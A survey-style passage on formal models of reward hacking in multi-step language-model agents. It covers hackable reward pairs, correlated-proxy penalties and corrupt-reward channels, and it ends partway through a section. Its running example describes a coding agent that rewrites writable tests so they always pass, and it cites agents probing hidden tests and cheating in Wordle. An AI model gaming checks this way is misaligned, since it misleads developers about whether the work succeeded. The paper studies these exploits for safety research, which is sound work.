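# Formal models of reward hacking in agents trained over many steps

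## Reward hacking and training over many steps

Reward hacking happens when an AI system scores well on the proxy reward, which is the measure its training optimises, but badly on the true reward, which is what its designer wanted. The true reward can seldom be computed, so training needs a proxy. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists familiar proxies such as user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for working code. In an early case of reward hacking, a boat in a racing game sped in circles collecting powerups and never completed the race.

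The grader is whatever produces the proxy reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three main kinds used for language models: a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer; a language model acting as judge; and a program, such as a set of unit tests or a checker for mathematical answers. A program doesn't rely on guesses about human taste, which makes it seem the safest of the three, but Wang and colleagues point out that it checks only the final result, not how the model reached it. According to the US standards institute NIST, developers have begun to encounter reward hacking as they turn to reinforcement learning to train models on complex programming tasks.

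### States, actions and returns

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a reward, and an update makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the system acts in a series of steps. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state, a reward function $R(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

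The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. One policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. Whether it is the best policy depends on how fast the room warms and cools.

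Running a policy produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards. Its return is the discounted sum

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

and the value of the policy, $J(\pi)$, is the return it gets on average. With $\gamma = 1$ a reward counts the same whenever it comes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives at the fiftieth step counts for about 0.61.

### One response, one score

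When developers train a chatbot on human preferences, most of this formalism goes unused. The prompt is the only state and the whole response is the only action. The grader gives one score, which ends the episode (one attempt at a task, from the first prompt to the final score). Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) call this a degenerate MDP with a horizon of one step in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. The objective is then the average score of a response, and nothing the model writes affects which prompt comes next.

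Each token in the response, roughly a word fragment, can also be treated as a separate action. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how training assigns credit to the parts of an attempt, does this for models that reason at length before answering. The state is still only the prompt plus the text so far, and each action only adds a token to that text.

The update is simple in outline. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, the grader scores them, and training pushes up the probability of responses that beat some baseline and pushes down the rest. In REINFORCE, one of the oldest methods of this family, the direction of the update is

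$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(r(a^{(i)}) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^{(i)} \mid s_0)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $N$ for the number of responses, $s_0$ for the prompt and $b$ for the baseline. Suppose two of four responses pass a checker and the baseline is their average score, 0.5. The two that passed become more likely and the other two less. Why a response passed does not enter the formula anywhere, so a response that fooled the checker gets the same push as one that solved the problem.

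### Many actions, often one score

An agent is a language model that acts through tools. It reads files, runs commands or searches the web, and receives each result as text before it acts again. The standard model is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations that give only partial information about the state. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a text adventure in which the agent types that it will go south and reads that it is in front of a garden. The state also includes the rest of the map, which the agent can't see. Because a single observation reveals so little of the state, the policy chooses actions based on the history $h_t$, which is everything the agent has seen and done so far in the episode, and is written $\pi(a \mid h_t)$.

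Zhang and colleagues divide an agent's actions into plain text, which doesn't change the environment, and structured actions, which either fetch information or modify the environment. Their objective is the discounted sum of rewards over the whole episode, which can include small rewards for intermediate steps. Recent training recipes for coding agents mostly omit these intermediate rewards. *SWE-Master* (2026) gives a reward of 1 if the agent's patch passes every unit test, including tests that failed before the patch and tests that already passed, and 0 otherwise. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses the same all-or-nothing score, with no credit for intermediate steps. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) also assigns its main reward to the whole trajectory, based on whether the agent completed the task, but adds penalties for exceeding the turn limit and for badly formatted tool calls.

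When an episode gets a single score at the end, the simplest version of the training update weights every action in the episode by that score. If an agent works carefully for forty steps, then cheats on the forty-first and passes, all forty-one actions become more likely. More refined methods estimate which turn earned the score, but they also start from the score the grader gave.

### Hackable pairs

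The best-known formal account of when a proxy can go wrong comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. It rests on visit counts, which record how often, in discounted expectation, a policy takes each action in each state:

$$F^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, \mathbb{1}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, and 0 otherwise. The value of a policy is then the sum of its visit counts weighted by reward, $J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$. Two policies with the same visit counts have the same value under any reward function of this kind.

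Now fix an environment and a set of policies $\Pi$. Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are a hackable pair if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in $\Pi$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In words, the two reward functions rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. If $R_1$ is the proxy and $R_2$ the true reward, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Ties do not count, so two policies with equal proxy reward are not such a pair, even if one has higher true reward.

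Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, and the owner values all three equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. If the proxy omits the kitchen, [1, 1, 0], the pair of rewards is unhackable. A policy that scores higher than another on this proxy must clean at least one more room out of the attic and bedroom, and it can lose at most one room by skipping the kitchen, so its true reward is at least as high. If the proxy counts only the attic, [1, 0, 0], the pair is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, while their true rewards are 1 and 2.

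Whether a proxy is hackable depends on which policies are in the set. If the robot may randomise, [1, 1, 0] fails as well, because cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, scores higher than cleaning the kitchen on the proxy (0.5 against 0) but lower on the true reward (0.5 against 1). Skalse and colleagues prove that once all randomised policies are allowed, every pair of rewards is hackable unless both rank the policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same value. They also caution that hackability does not guarantee hacking. It means that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, but training may not find it.

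### A coding agent and a writable test file

For example, a coding agent might be asked to repair a faulty program over dozens of steps. The tests are in a file in the same directory, and the agent can read this file but at first cannot change it. When the agent stops, the grader runs the file and returns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 if the program really works. Partway through, the agent has to rebuild the project, and a mistake in the build script resets the file permissions. The agent lists the directory and finds that it can now write to the test file. It can continue the repair or replace the tests with ones that always pass.

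Replacing them would be reward tampering, which means raising the score by changing the grader or its inputs. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. Replacing them would also be a multi-step reward hack, an exploit that requires at least two steps, none of which is enough by itself. Here, the edit fails without the build, which earns no reward on its own.

Suppose, as an illustration, that honest work repairs the program in 60% of episodes, the original tests detect exactly those successes, and $\gamma = 1$. The honest policy then has an expected return of 0.6 under both rewards. A policy that runs the build, rewrites the tests and leaves the bug unfixed has a return of 1 under the proxy and 0 under the true reward. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so the pair of rewards is hackable under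 the definition. This comparison uses only the four returns, and doesn't consider when the opportunity to rewrite the tests appeared or what the agent had learned by then.

Real test beds come close to this arrangement. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in coding, the agent can view, edit and run every file in its directory, including the test cases and the testing script. Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, study reinforcement learning on coding tasks in which the model can rewrite the evaluator's code. In *Rufus-Air*, by contrast, the environment uploads the tests only when the agent has finished, which would close the loophole in the example but not every loophole. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, examined attacks on agent benchmarks and found some that read-only task files would not have stopped, including changes to the installed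 packages that a test run depends on.

### What a one-response model leaves out

The most obvious omission from models in which a single response ends the episode is the agent's ability to change its environment. In these models, the grader is a fixed function that takes the response as input. In the repair task, however, an action at step 20 can alter the file that computes the reward at step 40.

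Openings for reward hacking can also appear partway through an episode, which a one-step model cannot represent. In agent runs collected by Zheng and colleagues, the median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through the run and the median first success at 76%, after a stretch of legitimate work. Writable state was the most common trigger among those they could classify. However, these were evaluation runs, and researchers had set out to elicit some of the exploits. The weaknesses also existed before the runs began, so the figures show that agents reached them late, not that new weaknesses appeared partway through, as one does when the build script runs.

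An agent can learn about the grader over many steps. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with memory carried over and the hidden solution open to discovery. Many of the models that cheated needed several games to find the trick, but once they had used it, they nearly always used it again, because the history contained what they had learned. An agent may also probe the grader, which means acting to learn how it works. Rogero cites a case from the evaluator METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests.

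Finally, in a deferred exploit, the agent prepares or waits for the exploit at one step and carries it out at a later one. For example, an agent that reads the build script early could work out that the test file will become writable, prepare replacement tests and hold them until then. There is less direct evidence for this behavior. Zheng and colleagues found that reconnaissance starts early in a run while attempts come late. This fits an agent that is waiting for an opportunity, but it fits equally well an agent that first tries to do the task honestly and turns to the shortcut when it gets stuck.

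There are four views on how to formally model reward hacking over many steps. One is that existing theorems on hackable pairs cover long episodes, because the state can include files, permissions and the history. Another is that the model must include the grader as something the agent can change. A third is that the problem lies in what the grader cannot observe, since two episodes may produce identical observations but differ in what the designer cares about. The fourth is that the exploits an agent learns depend on the optimisation horizon, which is the number of later steps whose rewards count towards an action's value in training.

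## The view that existing hackability theorems already cover long episodes

The simplest position is that agents need no new theory. Whether an episode is a single chatbot answer or forty tool calls, each policy has one average return under the proxy and one under the true reward, and the definition of a hackable pair uses only those numbers. On this view, Skalse and colleagues' 2022 theorems already hold for agents, provided that the states of the MDP include everything the rewards depend on.

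### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues implies that nearly every pair of reward functions is hackable once all randomised policies are allowed, and it also applies to much smaller sets of policies. Two reward functions are equivalent if they put the policies in the same order, and a reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same value. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy and all others with close enough action probabilities. The theorem is that, on any set of policies containing an open set, every unhackable pair of non-trivial reward functions is equivalent.

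The theorem applies even if training reaches only good policies, because the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy return contains an open set. Harmless disagreements about bad policies are therefore not the only ones possible. The theorem also covers the set of almost deterministic policies, which contains an open set too.

The proof relies on the fact that a policy's value is linear in its visit counts. If the visit counts are the coordinates of a point, a reward function is a list of weights, and the points with equal value form a flat surface. If two reward functions have different surfaces through the same point, some directions from that point raise one value and lower the other. With two coordinates and weights of (1, 0) and (1, 1), for instance, a step of (1, −2) raises the first value by 1 and lowers the second by 1. Because the set is open, a small enough step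 in such a direction leads to another policy in the set. The reward functions rank these two policies in opposite orders, which is called a reversal. Unhackable reward functions must therefore share the same surface at that point. Since the surfaces are flat, the reward functions then agree on every tie between policies, which means they agree on the whole order.

### A shorter proof for policies with memory

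An agent chooses its actions based on the whole history, so it can act differently in the same situation depending on what came before. Skalse and colleagues call such policies non-stationary and give a shorter argument for this case.

Suppose that two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable on the set of all these policies. Then some policy $\pi^*$ has the highest value under both, namely a policy with the highest $J_2$ among those with the highest $J_1$. Any policy with a higher $J_2$ would have a lower $J_1$, which would be a reversal. For the same reason, some policy $\pi_\bot$ has the lowest value under both.

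Now let $\pi_\lambda$ be the policy that tosses a biased coin before the first step, then follows $\pi^*$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_\bot$ otherwise. Under each reward function its value is

$$J_i(\pi_\lambda) = \lambda J_i(\pi^*) + (1-\lambda) J_i(\pi_\bot).$$

Both $J_1(\pi_\lambda)$ and $J_2(\pi_\lambda)$ rise steadily with $\lambda$. For any policy $\pi$, there are therefore unique numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with $J_1(\pi) = J_1(\pi_\alpha)$ and $J_2(\pi) = J_2(\pi_\beta)$. If $\alpha < \beta$, the mixture halfway between them has a higher $J_1$ and a lower $J_2$ than $\pi$, which is a reversal. If $\alpha > \beta$, the reversal runs the other way. Without reversals, $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy, and both reward functions order the policies by this one number.

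The repair task, in which a build makes the test file writable, shows how this works. Suppose that no policy fixes the program in more than 60% of episodes, and consider four policies:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Repair honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Only rewrite the tests | 1 | 0 |
| Attempt the repair, then rewrite the tests | 1 | 0.6 |

The last policy is best under both rewards, and doing nothing is worst under both. A mixture that puts weight $\lambda$ on the last policy and the rest on doing nothing returns $\lambda$ under the proxy and $0.6\lambda$ under the true reward. It matches the proxy return of honest work at $\lambda = 0.6$, but matches its true return only at $\lambda = 1$. Halfway between, at $\lambda = 0.8$, the mixture returns 0.8 under the proxy and 0.48 under the true reward, while honest work returns 0.6 under both. The two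 rewards rank the mixture and honest work in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable even if the agent never uses the policy of only rewriting the tests.

Mixing requires memory because the agent has to stick to the result of a single coin toss. In Skalse and colleagues' hallway example, tossing a coin once and then always going left or always going right is very different from tossing it again at every step.

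### An agent's episode as an ordinary MDP

Skalse and colleagues consider only MDPs with finitely many states and rewards that depend on the current state and action. But an agent sees only part of its environment, and its score can depend on the whole episode. Treating the history as the state removes both difficulties.

Let $w$ stand for everything on the machine, including files, permissions and tests, and let $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ be the history of observations and actions. Assume a limit on the number of steps and on the length of each message, so that there are finitely many histories. When the agent takes action $a$, the probability of the next observation is

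$$P(o' \mid h_t, a) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid h_t)\,P(o' \mid w, a).$$

The term $P(w \mid h_t)$ is the same for every policy, because the history already contains the actions. The next history is the current one with $a$ and $o'$ added. Its probability depends only on the current history and action, as an MDP requires.

Next, let $g$ be the score that the grader gives at the end, and define the proxy as

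$$\hat{R}(h,a) = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}[\,g \mid h, a\,] & \text{if } a \text{ ends the episode} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is an ordinary reward on a state and an action. With $\gamma = 1$, a policy's value under this reward is the policy's average score. If a proof requires $\gamma < 1$, dividing the final reward by $\gamma^t$ gives the same value, since the history fixes $t$. Replacing the score with "the program works" in the same definition gives the true reward $R^*$. This construction turns any score on a whole trajectory into an ordinary reward, and Theorem 1 then applies.

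Tampering needs no separate treatment in this MDP. When the agent replaces the tests with ones that always pass, $w$ changes, the history records the edit, and the expected final score becomes 1. The function $\hat{R}$ stays the same, but the agent has reached a history to which it assigns a high value. Skalse and colleagues note that a reward function could in principle prohibit all tampering if the state captures the effects of tampering. They also regard the corrupted and uncorrupted rewards in corrupt-reward MDPs as exactly analogous to their own proxy and true rewards.

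*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which generalises Theorem 1, leaves partially observable environments to future work. The standard way to convert these into fully observable environments uses probability distributions over the hidden state as the new states, and there are infinitely many of these. Limiting episode length avoids that problem, but ten possible commands at each step, with one possible output each, still give $10^{40}$ histories after forty steps.

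The argument has a gap. An open set contains policies that vary independently at every history, and a network with a trillion weights can't vary its behaviour in $10^{40}$ independent ways. The policies that one network can express therefore contain no open set, so Theorem 1, which covers everything an agent could conceivably do, doesn't apply to them. For infinite sets without an open set, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an unhackable pair and one that doesn't. The gap makes no difference in the repair task, because the true and proxy rewards already rank honest work and only rewriting the tests in opposite orders.

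### When the set of policies is finite

Useful unhackable proxies can exist when the set of policies is finite, such as the set of all deterministic policies in a finite MDP. Skalse and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that if a finite set includes at least two policies with different visit counts, then for any reward function $R_1$ there is a non-trivial $R_2$ that is unhackable with respect to $R_1$ but not equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes $R_1$ into $-R_1$ and stops as soon as a strict ranking between two policies becomes a tie, before any ranking has reversed.

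In May 2026, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* added a missing condition, which is that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, the visit counts of each policy have the form $F^{\pi_0} + c_\pi (F^{\pi_1} - F^{\pi_0})$ for some number $c_\pi$, and its value is

$$J_R(\pi) = J_R(\pi_0) + c_\pi \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,\big(F^{\pi_1}(s,a) - F^{\pi_0}(s,a)\big).$$

Only the sign of the sum affects the order of the policies. A second reward function can therefore only keep the order, reverse it or make all the policies equal, and none of these gives the $R_2$ described in the original theorem. Two points always lie on a line, so the theorem fails for any set of exactly two policies. The correction is minor because larger sets easily meet the condition.

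Suppose, for example, that the only possible policies in the repair task are doing nothing, repairing honestly and only rewriting the tests, and that the developer subtracts 2 from the score whenever the test file has changed. The proxy returns are then 0, 0.6 and −1, and the true returns are 0, 0.6 and 0. The proxy and true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders, so the pair is unhackable. They aren't equivalent, because doing nothing and rewriting the tests tie under the true reward but not under the proxy. If the agent can also attempt the repair and then rewrite the tests, the pair is hackable again, because that policy returns −1 under the proxy and 0.6 under the true reward, while doing nothing returns 0 under both.

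This last reversal is of little concern, since training on the new proxy would discourage the policy that rewrites the tests after a repair. But the definition is symmetric, so behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward counts against a proxy as much as the opposite. Skalse and colleagues see this as the main problem with how strict their definition is. They give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

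### Rewards and environments in one theorem

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives hackability from a broader result. Two value functions have a value inversion if some policy is strictly better than another under the first and strictly worse under the second. The paper proves that any two non-trivial, non-equivalent value functions have a value inversion on every set of policies that contains an open set. When the value functions differ because the rewards differ, this is Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues. The result also covers value functions that differ because the transition probabilities differ.

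Value isn't linear in the transition probabilities, so the earlier proof doesn't apply. The new proof uses the fact that value in a finite MDP is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. At each policy, it compares the directions in which the two value functions rise fastest. If the directions differ, some small policy change raises one value and lowers the other. If they are the same throughout an open set of policies, the two value functions must rank all policies identically, because they are ratios of polynomials.

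The case for existing theory also extends to a second problem with agents, which is that developers often train them in copies of real systems. Suppose a build resets file permissions in the training sandbox but not on the company's server. Unless the two environments rank all policies in the same order, some change of policy will improve results in the sandbox and worsen them on the server (an inversion), even with a perfect reward function. The same paper derives a safe horizon, within which inversions stay below a chosen size.

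### Size, likelihood and timing

Theorem 1 has no condition on episode length, so it applies both to long episodes and to a single chatbot response, which is an MDP with one step. Nearly every proxy is hackable in both settings, so the theorem can't explain any difference between them.

Hackability also does not measure the size of the disagreement between the proxy and the true reward. A proxy can be hackable because of a disagreement of one part in a million or because anyone can overwrite the tests. Nor does it measure likelihood, since Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the path that training takes. They suggest that later work could ignore reversals below some size, or weight them by the chance that training encounters them. Timing is lost too, because each visit count in the MDP of histories belongs to a particular step, but the value of a policy adds them all together.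 Rewriting the tests at step 25 gives the same proxy and true returns as rewriting them at step 39.

Experiments can measure whether a model cheats, in which game it first cheats, and how often it then cheats again, none of which the definition covers. In the Wordle games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, five models faced the same score and the same hidden solution, so the pair of rewards was equally hackable for all of them. Two of the models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, never cheated in this setup.

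Some recent papers narrow the definition. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a training update induces reward hacking if it raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. This definition identifies when hacking arises in training, but not when it occurs in an episode. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) treats a response as a single step and considers only the policies with the highest proxy return. Its definition of hacking requires that, for each of these policies, some other policy has a lower proxy return and a higher true return.

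That condition fails in the repair task because attempting the repair and then rewriting the tests has the highest proxy return, and no policy has a higher true return. But if the developer adds even a tiny per-step penalty to the proxy, rewriting the tests without attempting the repair becomes the single best policy under the proxy, and the condition holds.

### Correlation under a reference policy

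In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) offer a fuller reply that still uses only ordinary MDPs and visit counts. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward for the behaviour they have in mind. A designer might use average speed as a proxy for short commutes because the two go together when people drive normally. They model this behaviour as a base policy $\pi_b$, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning.

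Let $\mu_\pi$ be the visit counts of a policy, scaled to add up to 1, and let $\hat{J}$ and $J^*$ be the average proxy and true rewards over these visits. A proxy is $r$-correlated if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_b}}\left[\frac{\hat{R}(s,a) - \hat{J}(\pi_b)}{\hat{\sigma}} \cdot \frac{R^*(s,a) - J^*(\pi_b)}{\sigma^*}\right] = r > 0,$$

where $\hat{\sigma}$ and $\sigma^*$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if this is true of some policy with the highest proxy return. In the traffic simulator, a car trained to maximise average speed stopped on the on-ramp and blocked it. Traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars behind it waited indefinitely.

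This definition excludes proxies that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It also uses the base policy's true return as a threshold, so a mediocre policy that beats the base policy isn't hacking. If the base policy in the repair task is honest work, only rewriting the tests is hacking, because its true return is 0 and honest work's is 0.6.

Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the change in true return:

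$$\frac{J^*(\pi) - J^*(\pi_b)}{\sigma^*} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\hat{J}(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi_b)}{\hat{\sigma}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\pi_b})}\right).$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_b} - 1$ over the new policy's visits, and it grows quickly when the new policy often does what the base policy rarely did. The bound holds as long as the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does. This bound motivates training on the proxy return minus a penalty of $\hat{\sigma}\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Whenever this penalised return is higher than the base policy's proxy return, the true return has improved too.

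This applies to the repair task if we treat each whole episode as one action. Suppose the base policy works honestly in 99% of episodes and does nothing but rewrite the tests in the other 1%. Its proxy return is 0.604, its true return is 0.594, and the correlation between the two is about 0.98. A policy that always rewrites the tests gains 0.396 in proxy return, but it makes such episodes 100 times as frequent, so $\chi^2$ is 99 and the penalty is about 0.98. The penalty also exceeds the proxy gain for smaller increases in cheating.

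The weakness is that setting the penalty requires knowing the correlation, which can't be measured without the true reward. If the base policy cheats in only one episode in a million, a developer who checks a thousand episodes will almost certainly see no cheating, measure a correlation of 1 and set the penalty to zero.

### Small changes over many steps

When the state is the whole history, only one sequence of actions and observations leads to each state. The ratio of visit counts is then a product over steps:

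$$\frac{\mu_\pi(h_t, a_t)}{\mu_{\pi_b}(h_t, a_t)} = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid h_i)}{\pi_b(a_i \mid h_i)}.$$

The environment's probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the ratio of path probabilities. If each action on a 40-step path becomes 5% more likely in relative terms, the whole path becomes $1.05^{40} \approx 7$ times as likely. A base policy that takes each action on the way to an exploit with probability 0.891 completes the path in about 1% of episodes. Raising that probability by 5%, to 0.936, increases the completion rate to about 7%.

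Developers who train chatbots on human preferences usually penalise changes in the probabilities of single actions, measured by the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action probabilities, averaged over steps, can't guarantee an improvement in true return. For any such penalty and any correlation below 1, they construct an MDP in which some policy scores better than the base policy on the penalised objective but has a lower true return. There, the agent has a small chance at each step of leaving a good state for a bad one, and it can't return. Doubling that chance barely changes the action probabilities, but the bad state's share of the time spent in the two states rises from half to about two-thirds.

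The experiments show the same problem in a simulator of insulin treatment, where the proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took actions close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true return over five training runs in four simulated tasks. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

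| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without a penalty, and penalising visit counts did better in every task. In the pandemic task, however, the visit-count penalty achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. The results also somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true return, which a developer normally couldn't identify. None of the four tasks involved a language model. Laidlaw and colleagues tested one separately, but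 it gave single responses, for which penalising actions and penalising visits are equivalent.

### Which states to count

For language-model agents, the advantage of penalising visit counts depends on the choice of state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a model writes token by token and the state is the text so far, the KL divergence between visit counts equals the discounted sum of the KL divergences at each action. They expect the two quantities to differ once developers train agents over many turns or with tools, but the product formula implies that they remain equal as long as the state is the full history. This holds even when tool outputs are random, because the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Treating histories as states brings agents under Theorem 1 but removes the difference between the two KL penalties, provided the developer sums the action penalty over the episode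 instead of averaging it.

The $\chi^2$ divergence doesn't take a logarithm, so it still treats long paths differently. For the path that became seven times as likely, the KL term is about 1.95 and the $\chi^2$ term about 6. Another option is to count visits to coarser states, such as the contents of the working directory. Many histories lead to the same directory, so an agent incurs little penalty for reaching an ordinary result by an unusual route, but a large one for leaving behind a rewritten test file. However, the guarantee requires both rewards to depend only on these coarser states, and the developer has to know in advance which features of the machine matter.

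Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, obtain a different guarantee by considering only two policies. Their method trains a policy on the proxy, collects preferences between that policy's episodes and those of a reference policy, uses these preferences to correct the proxy, mainly where it gave too much reward, and then repeats the process. They prove that if the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward. The corrected proxy and the true reward are then unhackable on the set of these two policies. The proof assumes error-free preferences over every pair of episodes.

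Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the same four tasks, with episodes of 100 to 5,760 steps and simulated, noisy preferences. It beat the reference policy in all four. In the glucose task, which had the longest episodes, further training on the repaired reward eventually worsened performance. The guarantee covers only the original pair of policies, and further training can produce others.

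## The view that the grader must be modelled as something the agent can change

If the state includes the whole history, tampering is just another way to reach a high score. The totals are right, but in the repair task they don't show whether the agent fixed the program or changed the tests. On a second view, the model should distinguish these cases by treating the grader as a separate part of the environment. A designer can then ask which actions affect the grader, and change the training so that the agent gains nothing by affecting it.

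### Rewards that pass through a faulty channel

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, define a corrupt-reward MDP as a tuple

$$\langle S, A, \mathcal{R}, T, R^*, C \rangle.$$

Here $S$ and $A$ are the states and actions, $\mathcal{R}$ is a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1, $T$ gives the transition probabilities and $R^*$ is the true reward. The new element is the corruption function $C$, which turns the true reward in each state into the reward that the agent observes:

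$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(R^*(s)).$$

In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, $C_s$ maps every true reward to an observed reward of 1, and elsewhere it leaves the reward unchanged. For a coding agent, the equivalent state is a directory with rewritten tests.

The agent must do well by the true reward $R^*$ while seeing only the observed reward $\hat{R}$. Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, the true reward an agent loses over $t$ steps compared with the best policy for someone who knew the environment. By their no-free-lunch theorem, if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

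The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. The mirror has the true reward $1 - R^*$ and the corruption function $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$. Both environments produce the same observed rewards, since

$$C^-_s(1 - R^*(s)) = C_s(R^*(s)),$$

so the agent behaves identically in both. If it collects a total true reward of $G$ in the original, it collects $t - G$ in the mirror. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect in the original, which makes $t - m$ the highest total in the mirror. The agent's regret is $M - G$ in the original and $(t - m) - (t - G) = G - m$ in the mirror. These add up to $M - m$, so one of them is at least half of $M - m$. Applying this to the environment with the largest $M - m$ gives the theorem.

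The robot therefore can't determine from rewards alone whether the shower is corrupt and baking cakes is good, or the reverse. It needs an assumption about the corruption that doesn't come from the rewards.

Mild assumptions about the environment don't protect an agent from corrupt rewards. Everitt and colleagues construct environments with $n$ risky states, at most two of them corrupt, in which high rewards are common and the agent can reach any state and stay there. An agent that maximises observed reward can still lose $1 - 1/n$ per step in the long run, out of a maximum of 1. A Bayesian agent that distrusts its reward signal, treating observed reward only as evidence and maximising the true reward it expects, can lose just as much. After exploring, it settles on the state that looks best given the evidence, but that state is the worst one in some other environment with the same observed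 rewards.

The problem arises because the agent can observe the shower's reward only while in the shower. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets an agent in one state observe the reward of another. If at most $q$ states are corrupt and the agent can observe a given state's reward from more than $2q$ states, a majority vote reveals the true reward. They prove that an agent can then learn the true reward function $R^*$ in a finite expected number of steps, and that the Bayesian agent's average regret falls to zero. For a coding agent, this would resemble running the tests on several machines when the agent has interfered with only a few of them. The vote doesn't help if the judgement itself is wrong, as when a human supervisor misjudges a situation in the same way whichever state the agent observes it from.

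### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

A corrupt-reward MDP has only one kind of feedback, the reward for the current state. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, generalise it to a corrupt-feedback MDP,

$$(S, A, D, K, p, f, r, \gamma, c),$$

where $p$ is the distribution over starting states, $f$ gives the transitions and $r$ is the true reward, used only to evaluate the agent. At each step the agent takes an action and also submits a query from the set $K$. The supervisor answers with some feedback $d$ from the set $D$, computed by a function $\delta(s,k)$ that the developer chooses. The agent receives $c(s', k, d)$, which depends on the state $s'$ that its action has led to.

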